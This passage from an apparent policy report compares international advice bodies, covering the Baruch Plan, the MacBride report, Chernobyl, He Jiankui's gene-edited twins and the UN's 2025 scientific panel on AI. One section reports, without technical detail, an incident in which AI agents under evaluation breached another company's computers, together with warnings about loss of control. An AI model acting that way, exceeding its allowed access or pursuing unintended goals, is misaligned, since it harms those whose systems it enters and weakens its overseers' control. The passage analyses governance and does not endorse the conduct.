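Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946 to show that both men followed the negotiations closely. Holloway cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, since they also wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain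 that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

Other critics blame the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued in 1946 that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Soviet officials also expected any UN authority to side with the United States, which together with its allies had a majority in the UN. Wu faults the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what Moscow needed.

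The third explanation is that no system of inspection could have satisfied both governments. Foreign inspectors would have needed access to mines and factories across the Soviet Union to be sure that it had no secret bomb plant. But the United States could also have used a list of those sites to choose bombing targets. Looser inspection would have reduced this risk but been useless to the United States, which failed even to foresee the Soviet test of 1949.

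Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better diplomacy would not have saved them. The timing supports their view, since Stalin committed himself to a bomb before anyone had drafted the American terms. Baruch's additions therefore probably made refusal easier to justify but did not cause it. The original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would also have let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process.

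Stalin's programme was partly a response to the American monopoly, and nobody can show that he would have refused every possible bargain. Without trusted inspection, no such bargain could be tested. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, as Gromyko proposed, it could not have found out whether Stalin had stopped building his.

### What later institutions kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest form of cooperation. Its inspectors check plants that governments and companies own, an arrangement close to the one Lilienthal's board had rejected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made these inspections compulsory for most of the world but let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep those weapons.

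Baruch's proposal that no country could veto punishment for violations was not adopted. When the International Atomic Energy Agency reports a violation, permanent members of the Security Council can still block a response. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea.

International ownership survived on a small scale. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Community became the legal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian programmes, though the companies that hold the material may use it freely. Euratom's founders may have taken this idea from the American act of 1946 as easily as from Lilienthal's board. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has also kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere. A few researchers want to revive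 the board's approach for AI, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most who study the Baruch Plan treat it as a warning.

### MacBride and the new information order

By the 1970s former colonies had a majority in most UN bodies, and many were unhappy with how news reached them. Four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the world's international news. An editor in Kenya often learned about Ghana from a report that had passed through London. Rich countries had also claimed many of the best radio frequencies and satellite positions, which usually went to whoever could use them first. Developing countries called for a "new world information and communication order", and the Soviet Union supported them.

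UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, set up a commission on the subject in 1977 to ease the dispute. Seán MacBride, an Irish winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, led its sixteen members. They included the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez, the American journalism professor Elie Abel and Sergei Losev, who ran the Soviet news agency TASS. According to UNESCO's *The MacBride Report* (1980), their mandate was to study "the totality of communication problems in modern societies".

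*Many Voices, One World*, published in 1980, made 82 recommendations. Many were practical, such as calls for poor countries to build up their own news agencies and broadcasters, pay less to transmit news, and get a fairer share of frequencies and satellite positions. Others were meant to protect journalists. The commissioners wanted governments to abolish censorship and give foreign correspondents access to a wide range of sources, including the government's opponents. They decided against special legal protection for reporters because someone would have had to determine who counted as a reporter, which could lead to licensing.

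They also criticized commercial media. They recommended favoring non-commercial forms of mass communication, limiting the concentration of ownership, reducing advertisers' influence over editors and requiring foreign media companies to meet conditions set by national law.

All sixteen members accepted the report, but some attached objections. Losev disagreed with the passage on censorship, which he considered a matter for each country's own laws. Abel disagreed with several criticisms of private media.

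### Why the two sides read it differently

Supporters of the new order argued that a free flow of information meant little when nearly all of it flowed one way. They said a government could not explain itself abroad if foreign companies chose which of its affairs to report, and a country without transmitters or trained journalists had press freedom only in theory. The commissioners also did not want every country to copy one system, and saw "no place for the universal application of preconceived models" (*The MacBride Report 1980*, 2011).

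Western critics worried less about the call for more transmitters than about who would control them. In many countries that wanted a new order, the government owned the main newspapers and broadcasters. A national communication policy or a rule about responsible reporting could help these governments silence their critics. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and UNESCO at a Crossroads* complained that the campaign attacked Western "monopolies" but said little about state monopolies. The Christian Science Monitor's *The US and the UN* reported that some journalists in poorer countries shared these fears.

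The critics had more reason to distrust some of the governments behind the campaign than to call the report itself a plan for censorship. MacBride's commissioners had rejected licensing, and Humanists International called the proposed restrictions on journalists dangerous but acknowledged that UNESCO's members had defeated them. But the recommendations on ownership and foreign companies gave national governments wide discretion, and nothing in the report could stop a repressive government from adopting those recommendations and ignoring the passage on censorship.

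UNESCO's general conference in Belgrade in 1980 approved a general statement of principles for a new order but did not adopt the 82 recommendations as a programme. At the suggestion of the United States, it also created a fund for media projects in poor countries. The fund still exists, but donors gave it little money.

The dispute led Congress in 1982 to prohibit American payments to UNESCO if it implemented any policy to license journalists or restrict the free flow of information. The State Department reported in February 1983 that UNESCO was not implementing any such policy and that its programmes generally served American interests.

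### Why the United States and Britain left

Ten months later, on 28 December 1983, Secretary of State George Shultz gave notice that the United States would leave. He accused UNESCO of politicising nearly every subject, showing hostility to "a free society and a free press", and letting its budget grow without restraint, according to American Theatre's *U.S. to Exit UNESCO* (1984). UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, replied by distinguishing what member states said at meetings from what the organisation did. The United States left at the end of 1984. Britain made similar complaints about politics, management and cost when it gave notice that November, and it left a year later.

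The United States had grievances with UNESCO besides the information order, which American Theatre blamed for the American decision to leave. Congress had suspended payments in the 1970s after UNESCO excluded Israel from a regional group, as Time's *Angry at its leftist tilt, the U.S. pulls out* recounts. The Palestine Liberation Organization received 7 per cent of UNESCO's fellowships and study grants between 1981 and 1983. American officials also had a very poor relationship with M'Bow, and the Reagan administration was sceptical of UN agencies in general. The administration said its departure should serve as a warning to others, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*.

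The information order was probably not the only reason the United States left UNESCO. The State Department's report of early 1983 was favourable, and UNESCO did nothing in the following months to put licensing into practice. Britain and the United States also stayed out for years after UNESCO effectively abandoned the new order in 1989, returning in 1997 and 2003 respectively. The United States left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time at the end of December 2026. Its later quarrels with UNESCO have been mainly about Israel and the Palestinians.

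The dispute was probably the main influence on who defended UNESCO in the United States. The New York Times and the Washington Post often disagreed with Reagan but approved of the withdrawal, as the Heritage Foundation noted with satisfaction in *UNESCO*. News organisations had a direct interest in the dispute and had covered it for years. Without it, Reagan might still have withdrawn, but he would have faced more opposition. Even so, some critics of the new order wanted to stay in UNESCO and fight. Kroeger's *UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform* reports that Leonard Sussman, who had long campaigned against the new order, told a Senate committee that returning to UNESCO would be difficult.

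### A veto and a withdrawal

In 1946 the United States had majority support, but the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1980 the United States was in the minority at UNESCO and had no veto. However, it paid about a quarter of UNESCO's annual budget of nearly 200 million dollars, according to American Theatre's *U.S. Exits UNESCO* (1985), so it could seriously damage the organization by leaving.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission failed because its members represented governments that could not agree. The members of the MacBride Commission, like those of the World Commission on Dams, agreed among themselves, but the American member, Elie Abel, did not commit Washington to anything by accepting the report.

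The two powers also had different things at stake. The Soviet Union believed that accepting the Baruch Plan would leave it defenceless against a rival with atomic bombs. The United States could have stayed in UNESCO and ignored every one of MacBride's recommendations without breaking any rule. It objected mainly to what other governments might do with UNESCO's approval, and to paying for it.

The CIA expected the Soviet Union to exploit an American withdrawal by pushing harder for the licensing of journalists. Instead, UNESCO lost much of its income, Gorbachev lost interest in the campaign, and the organisation turned to other subjects. *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO* (2010) notes that UNESCO let *Many Voices, One World* go out of print.

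Governments revived part of the argument in a form that more of them could accept. In 1989 the European Community told broadcasters to reserve most of their airtime for European programmes where practicable, largely because it feared American dominance of television. In 2005 UNESCO's members voted 148 to 2 for a treaty confirming that governments may support and protect their own film, music and broadcasting. The European Community and China joined it. The United States, which had returned to UNESCO two years earlier, voted against the treaty and has never joined it.

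## Advice after a crisis: Chernobyl and gene-edited babies

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to open its nuclear sites to foreign officials. Forty years later, after the Chernobyl accident, it gave foreign experts a detailed account of what had gone wrong and signed two treaties on nuclear accidents. Some researchers conclude from such cases that governments act on international advice about dangerous technology only after a disaster.

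In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply a version of this argument to AI. They think better summits and clearer principles cannot produce binding rules while the United States and China each seek an advantage and other countries mainly want access to the technology. Rapid progress, they argue, "may only become possible when the costs of inaction become too great". A crisis would weaken the opponents of an agreement, but only until attention moved elsewhere.

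Wilkinson and colleagues do not welcome crises and accept that many produce bad rules or none. They think the result depends on whether people see a shared danger, others accept someone's authority to act, suitable institutions already exist, and the main players' interests coincide for long enough. They mention Chernobyl only briefly, as a disaster that forced governments to accept treaties that Cold War tensions had blocked. But those tensions had not stopped American and Soviet experts from working together on the subject before 1986.

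### What was ready before Chernobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first worked on a treaty about emergency help in the 1960s. Governments decided that a general agreement could not be reached, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In 1967 the agency sent its model texts to member states as guidance instead (IAEA Bulletin, 1986).

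Interest revived after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that in a 1982 survey, 44 of 56 countries told the agency they might need outside help in a major accident. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a treaty. Other officials expected the negotiations to take too long, so the agency asked experts to write voluntary guidelines that a later treaty could use.

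The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered matters such as who directs a foreign rescue team and who pays for it. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised neighbouring states to report any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Soviet and American experts took part in the meetings that produced each text.

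### Two treaties in five months

The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government disclosed the accident nearly three days later, and only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Soviet experts had helped to write the guidelines, but the government still did not warn its neighbours. When reporters asked what a treaty would have changed, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

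On 21 May the agency's board asked government experts to draft two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance, and to take the guidelines into account. The experts finished in mid-August. The agency's members adopted both texts by consensus on 26 September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them immediately.

The notification treaty uses the guidelines' unusual phrase "radiological safety significance" to define which accidents a state must report. It also requires much the same information, including the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather and any protective measures. This is strong evidence that the drafters used the earlier advice. The accident led governments to accept an obligation in 1986 that they had avoided for twenty years, and the guidelines help explain how they drafted it so quickly.

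The Soviet Union ratified the notification treaty in December 1986, China in 1987 and the United States in 1988. The European Community went further in December 1987 by requiring member states to notify the others whenever they took widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency, even if no radiation was likely to cross a border.

### What stayed voluntary

The Netherlands had asked for a similar rule in Vienna, but the conference set it aside. The treaty applies only if a release is likely to cross a border and matter to another country, and the government of the country where the accident happened judges this first. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said his government had delayed because it did not realise that contamination would spread abroad. A government could give the same explanation under the treaty. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations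 across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government reported one.

Governments also left nuclear weapons out of the notification duty, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents that might affect their neighbours. The agency's safety standards for power stations remained recommendations, and its operating-safety inspectors could still visit only by invitation.

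In 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges them to regulate civil nuclear power stations but has no penalties. Each member reports on its own performance every three years, and the others review the report. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power station had joined, though a convention that leaves enforcement to its members is easier to join. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA consider the reviews more useful than sceptics had expected.

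Other nuclear accidents did not lead to new treaties. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, compared several disasters and found that agreement was more likely when harm crossed borders, its source was clear, governments shared interests, and an institution and a workable solution already existed. Three Mile Island released little radiation, so other countries treated it mainly as an American problem. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed stricter binding rules on reactor design, but in February 2015 the members of the safety convention adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Treaties on notification, assistance and safety already existed when the Fukushima accident happened, so it exposed fewer gaps in the law.

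A disaster is not always necessary either. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol set the ozone hole aside and relied on predictions of future damage, though The Option Space credits the hole with creating the urgency behind the agreement.

### How the advisory group changed its account

While governments were preparing the treaties, the agency tried to find out why the reactor had exploded. From 25 to 29 August, Soviet scientists in Vienna answered questions from a large group of foreign experts. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a small panel that advises the director general, then had one week to write a report. The government experts had already finished drafting the treaties, so neither the meeting nor the report could have influenced what the treaties required.

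The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) largely accepted the Soviet explanation. Operators had been testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly supply emergency power. According to the report, they broke basic rules, withdrew most of the control rods and switched off safety systems. The report also described a design weakness: at low power, extra steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. It warned that some details would probably prove wrong.

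Two later Soviet inquiries showed that the design was worse than the group had realised. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the group explained how the emergency shutdown itself may have triggered the explosion. The control rods absorbed neutrons to slow the reaction, but most also had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing section. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. Engineers had noticed this effect at a Lithuanian power station in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them before the accident.

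The group also withdrew several accusations against the operators. It had said in its first report that operating rules restricted running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no rule forbade it. It had also claimed that an automatic shutdown the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor, but now thought this was probably wrong. It still criticised the operators for improvising. After failing to reach the planned 700 megawatts, they had gone ahead with the test at 200, with almost all the rods withdrawn.

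The group's mistakes about the cause of the accident did not weaken the treaties, because a duty to warn neighbours is useful whatever the cause. A treaty on reactor safety written that September would have been more vulnerable to those mistakes, since negotiators relying on the first report might have concentrated on discipline in the control room and missed the flaw in the control rods. The group had little time and depended for its evidence on the Soviet government, which had not disclosed how the rods behaved.

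### The gene-edited twins

On 26 November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV normally uses to enter human cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to keep him from infecting his children. Changes to an embryo's genes, including any mistakes, can also pass to later generations.

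International advice against such experiments already existed. In December 2015, the organisers of a summit hosted by American, British and Chinese scientific academies had declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 also prohibited the practice but carried only weak penalties. He Jiankui ignored both the advice and the rules, and used a forged ethics approval.

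After the announcement, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society created an international commission on when, if ever, such editing might be acceptable. It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably. It also said the first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child who is genetically theirs. The World Health Organization (WHO) appointed its own committee, which concentrated on oversight and recommended a public registry of research and a way for people to report suspected illegal work.

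Most of the relevant national rules came before either report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The European Union bans gene therapy trials that alter the genes people pass on, and repeats the ban in a 2014 law |
| December 2015 | Congress stops the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials with edited embryos |
| November 2018 | He announces the twins' birth |
| December 2019 | A Chinese court sentences He to three years in prison |
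| May 2020 | China adopts a civil code with an article on research involving human genes and embryos |
| September 2020 | The academies' commission reports |
| December 2020 | China makes implanting an edited embryo a crime in serious cases |
| July 2021 | The WHO committee reports |
| July 2024 | China's science ministry issues ethical guidance on human genome editing |

The commissions had little to change in Europe or the United States. A US rule already barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review applications for trials involving gene-edited embryos, so researchers could not get permission for one. Congress has to renew the rule regularly. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a spending bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

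China changed its law the most, and the scandal is the most likely reason. The court had convicted He of practising medicine illegally because no law dealt specifically with edited embryos. Legislators added the new offence to a draft in October 2020, about six weeks after the academies' commission reported, so the timing does not rule out its influence. But the government had already published draft regulations in February 2019, and the commission described how a country might eventually permit some uses, whereas the Chinese law sets a prison term of up to seven years with no exception for approved treatment. The WHO committee reported too late to have shaped the Chinese law.

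Both bodies may still have influenced what officials said and how they planned to supervise research. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to create more edited babies. The WHO committee had already called such work irresponsible at its first meeting that March. In October the Russian health ministry endorsed the WHO position and said such treatment would be premature. The ministry's statement is better evidence of influence than the Chinese law, although the ministry also had reason to avoid a scandal like China's.

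China's 2024 guidance rules out clinical use of heritable gene editing for now. Officials may consider it only once the risks are understood, the methods are safe and effective, and society broadly agrees. These conditions are very close to those of the 2015 summit, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted. The summit's advice did not stop He Jiankui, but Chinese officials could use it when they wrote rules after the scandal.

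### Preparing advice and avoiding haste

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties on AI now, so that governments can adopt them quickly in a crisis. They also want governments to agree in advance on which risks are unacceptable and to give national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond. They think drafting could start before governments settle the hardest disputes, including how to enforce a treaty.

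Chernobyl supports the advice to draft early. Before the accident, American and Soviet experts had agreed on much of the wording of the notification treaty, and both governments belonged to an agency that could call a meeting. But Chernobyl also shows the risk of putting off enforcement, because forty years later the treaty still depends on governments to report their own accidents.

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026) want governments to do more than prepare drafts. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they called for an international AI agency as UN members met in Geneva that July. Their proposal would provide the institution needed for a quick response, but governments would have to accept before a crisis what Wilkinson and colleagues expect them to accept only afterward.

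An advisory body can also arrange in advance to obtain evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. After a serious accident, investigators might therefore depend on the company responsible for information, much as the nuclear advisory group depended on the Soviet government. Advance agreements to preserve records and give outside experts access to them would reduce this dependence.

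Even with good access, investigators may need years to establish what went wrong. Governments can quickly adopt duties to warn others, keep evidence and provide help, since these do not depend on the cause. Detailed safety rules do depend on the cause, so waiting for a fuller investigation or setting a date to revise them is safer. The nuclear safety convention took eight years after Chernobyl, which gave its drafters time to learn about the control rods.

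## The international bodies on AI and how they are built

The international bodies on AI that exist in late 2026 can only study, discuss and recommend. No global body can order an AI company to preserve its records or open them to investigators. The most important of the existing bodies is a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Governments sponsor a separate report on AI safety and meet once a year in a UN forum. A UN agency has also set up a commission of presidents and company heads.

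### The proposals of 2023

In July 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors compared several possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would try to agree on what the most capable systems could do and what dangers they posed. Ho and his co-authors warned that future capabilities would be hard to predict and that governments might politicise the work. That October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an international panel on AI safety, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

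The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened an advisory body on AI the same month, a commission of 39 eminent persons. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a worldwide dialogue on AI, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Within days, governments agreed to create both in a declaration called the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats had already put both ideas into the first draft of the compact that April, so the final report cannot have been their source, though the commission's interim report of December 2023 may have been.

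### Forty experts

The UN General Assembly set the new panel's mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution of 26 August 2025. The panel's forty members summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views.

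The panel is not allowed to deal with military uses of AI. Like the fallout committee's purely technical mandate, this limit may make the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but it also prevents the panel from addressing autonomous weapons.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Guterres picked forty, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, as Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* reported. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members promise not to take instructions from any government. On 3 March they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who was one of Ho's co-authors in 2023, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

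The limit on nationality has less effect than it seems to. *Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists two Americans, both university professors, but eleven members hold posts at American universities or companies. It lists the employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy.

Some members could take the panel's findings directly to officials at home. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government helped establish. The official biographies of the two Americans list no comparable role with the US government.

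### The preliminary report and the first brief

On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on subjects ranging from agriculture to child safety. Its main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control it. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma": they can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced systems. It counted more than forty types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company promises, but found little evidence of how well any of them works.

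The members acknowledged that they could not say whether the time AI saves on particular tasks will make whole economies more productive, how AI will change the number and quality of jobs, or how much it increases the danger of a deliberately created pandemic. The executive summary has no equivalent of the climate panel's date for net zero, so even a willing government would have no figure to copy into law.

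The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The brief defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to pursue goals their developers did not intend. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

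The panel's page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. The panel drew its evidence from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. It may have to correct its account, as the nuclear advisory group did after Chernobyl. To prepare for this, it released the brief as an unedited first version and promised to post updates.

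### A faster panel without a government veto

The AI panel copies the climate panel's ban on policy advice but not its procedure.

| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a main report | Six to eight years | One year (under four months for the first) |
| Who appoints the experts | An elected bureau, from nominations | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
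| Who sets the rules of procedure | All member governments | The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside experts and governments, in three rounds | No procedure fixed in advance |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel's own members |

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations how this design came about. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel to invent its own working methods.

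In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which a committee of experts would write the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it, to give the report more political legitimacy. The negotiators did not adopt this arrangement.

Fast reporting is a clear advantage. The preliminary report cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would multiply by three to eight in the year between two reports. An assessment that took seven years would be useless as a guide to current systems, and even an annual one needs the briefs to keep it up to date.

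The drawback is that the AI panel's work gets less checking. Its members met for three days in Madrid and more than sixty times online before publishing, and they described wider consultation with outside experts as a later step. Oweke points out that the panel's thematic briefs receive even less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

Governments do not approve the text, so delegations cannot remove an embarrassing graph as they did in Berlin in 2014. It also means that no government has accepted the findings, and a government that dislikes them can call them the opinion of forty individuals. Even the members did not have to endorse every point in the report.

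A government cannot veto a sentence the panel writes, but a large group of governments could cut its funding or close it. The panel depends on voluntary contributions, its members' terms end in 2029, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue its mandate during a review of the Global Digital Compact that starts in 2027.

### The dispute over donors and employers

Governments from rich and poor countries agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, according to Oweke. He doubts it can be, because four of its forty members work mainly for such companies in the United States. The panel thanks four donors in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay.

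A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that naming donors was not enough, because the panel had not disclosed how much each donor gave or on what conditions. They also complained that it had not published any member's declaration of interests. They stressed that they had no evidence that donors or companies had captured the panel. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was criticising its execution, not the idea.

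International scientific bodies differ in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database. The climate panel keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its declarations and to have a similar committee, with rules on when members must step aside. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates and members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

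The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. The newspaper said the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's general position, in the panel's *FAQ*, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict, and that this helps keep their advice impartial. The *FAQ* also says that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

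That answer addresses pressure from the UN better than pressure from companies. A declaration that only officials can read may help them manage a conflict of interest, but outsiders can't check whether they have. Publishing the declarations and the size of each donation would take little effort.

Removing everyone with industry ties would be a more doubtful remedy. The ozone technology panel relied on company engineers. But many of them worked for companies that used CFCs and could switch to substitutes, whereas Microsoft, Google and Meta sell the technology the AI panel is judging. The Oxford researchers' *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* took a middle course: it would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee but allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

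Critics also think the panel's choice of subjects is biased. Tucker and colleagues argue that the preliminary report gives too much space to advanced AI and catastrophe, which prominent members study, and too little to the harm that existing systems do. They add that the members warn against relying on developers' own safety tests but use developers' data for many of their claims about AI's abilities. The panel can hardly avoid using this data, because it is only allowed to summarise existing research and companies produce much of it. It could still state more clearly which figures come from companies.

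In October, three of the same critics responded to the thematic brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They argued that the panel had treated a company's careless security as a mystery about how machines behave, and they would rather make companies legally liable for such failures than look for technical solutions. The panel had discussed liability, but it considered causation and reasonable care hard to establish for advanced AI. It had also described the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, so the critics dispute its emphasis more than its facts. The panel chose a security failure at OpenAI as the subject of its first brief, which a panel that protected the industry would be unlikely to do.

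### The International AI Safety Report

An older assessment covers some of the same subjects as the UN panel, which calls itself the first global scientific body on AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, thirty countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support a report on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio, who has chaired the report from the start, describes it in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* as inspired by the climate panel. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. A second edition followed in February 2026.

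Like the UN panel, this is an assessment panel without line-by-line approval. Governments nominate experts who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Its report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, so it can go into more detail than the UN report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that Bengio, at a session on the second edition, named the rapid rise of AI agents as a key new risk. The UN panel made the same subject the theme of its first brief seven months later.

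The two reports are not independent, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma. When they agree, governments should not count that as two separate findings. But having two reports makes it harder for governments to silence the assessment of AI risk, because neither sponsor could end both. The British government provides the Safety Report's secretariat, and the UN panel relies on the General Assembly.

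### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the scientific panel. All member states can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. They meet for no more than two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The panel presents its annual report at the meeting, and the two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

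The Dialogue most resembles the UN's open working groups on cyberspace, but it ends with a co-chairs' summary instead of an agreed text. Such a summary commits nobody, so governments can discuss AI with little risk, but also little result. This may change at the second Dialogue, set for May 2027 according to the panel's page on its *Preliminary Report*. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Governments will then have more reason to argue about the wording, as they did in the cyber groups.

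### Joint tests and technical standards

The nearest equivalent to the seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the American and British institutes. In joint exercises, several members have given AI systems the same tests and compared the results. This lets them agree on methods before a dispute arises, as the seismologists did. But the seismologists came from both Cold War blocs, whereas China is not a member of the AI network, so the Chinese government may give little weight to results that the American and British governments accept.

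AI also has a standing technical committee, a joint subcommittee that the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, set up in 2017 to write voluntary standards. Its best-known standard, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Regulators can copy this procedure, but it sets no numerical limit like the radiation commission's 20 millisieverts a year. The commission could recommend that limit because doctors and engineers everywhere measured doses in the same way. No comparable unit exists for the danger of an AI system, and the UN panel considers methods of evaluating AI badly underdeveloped.

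### The AI for Good Global Commission

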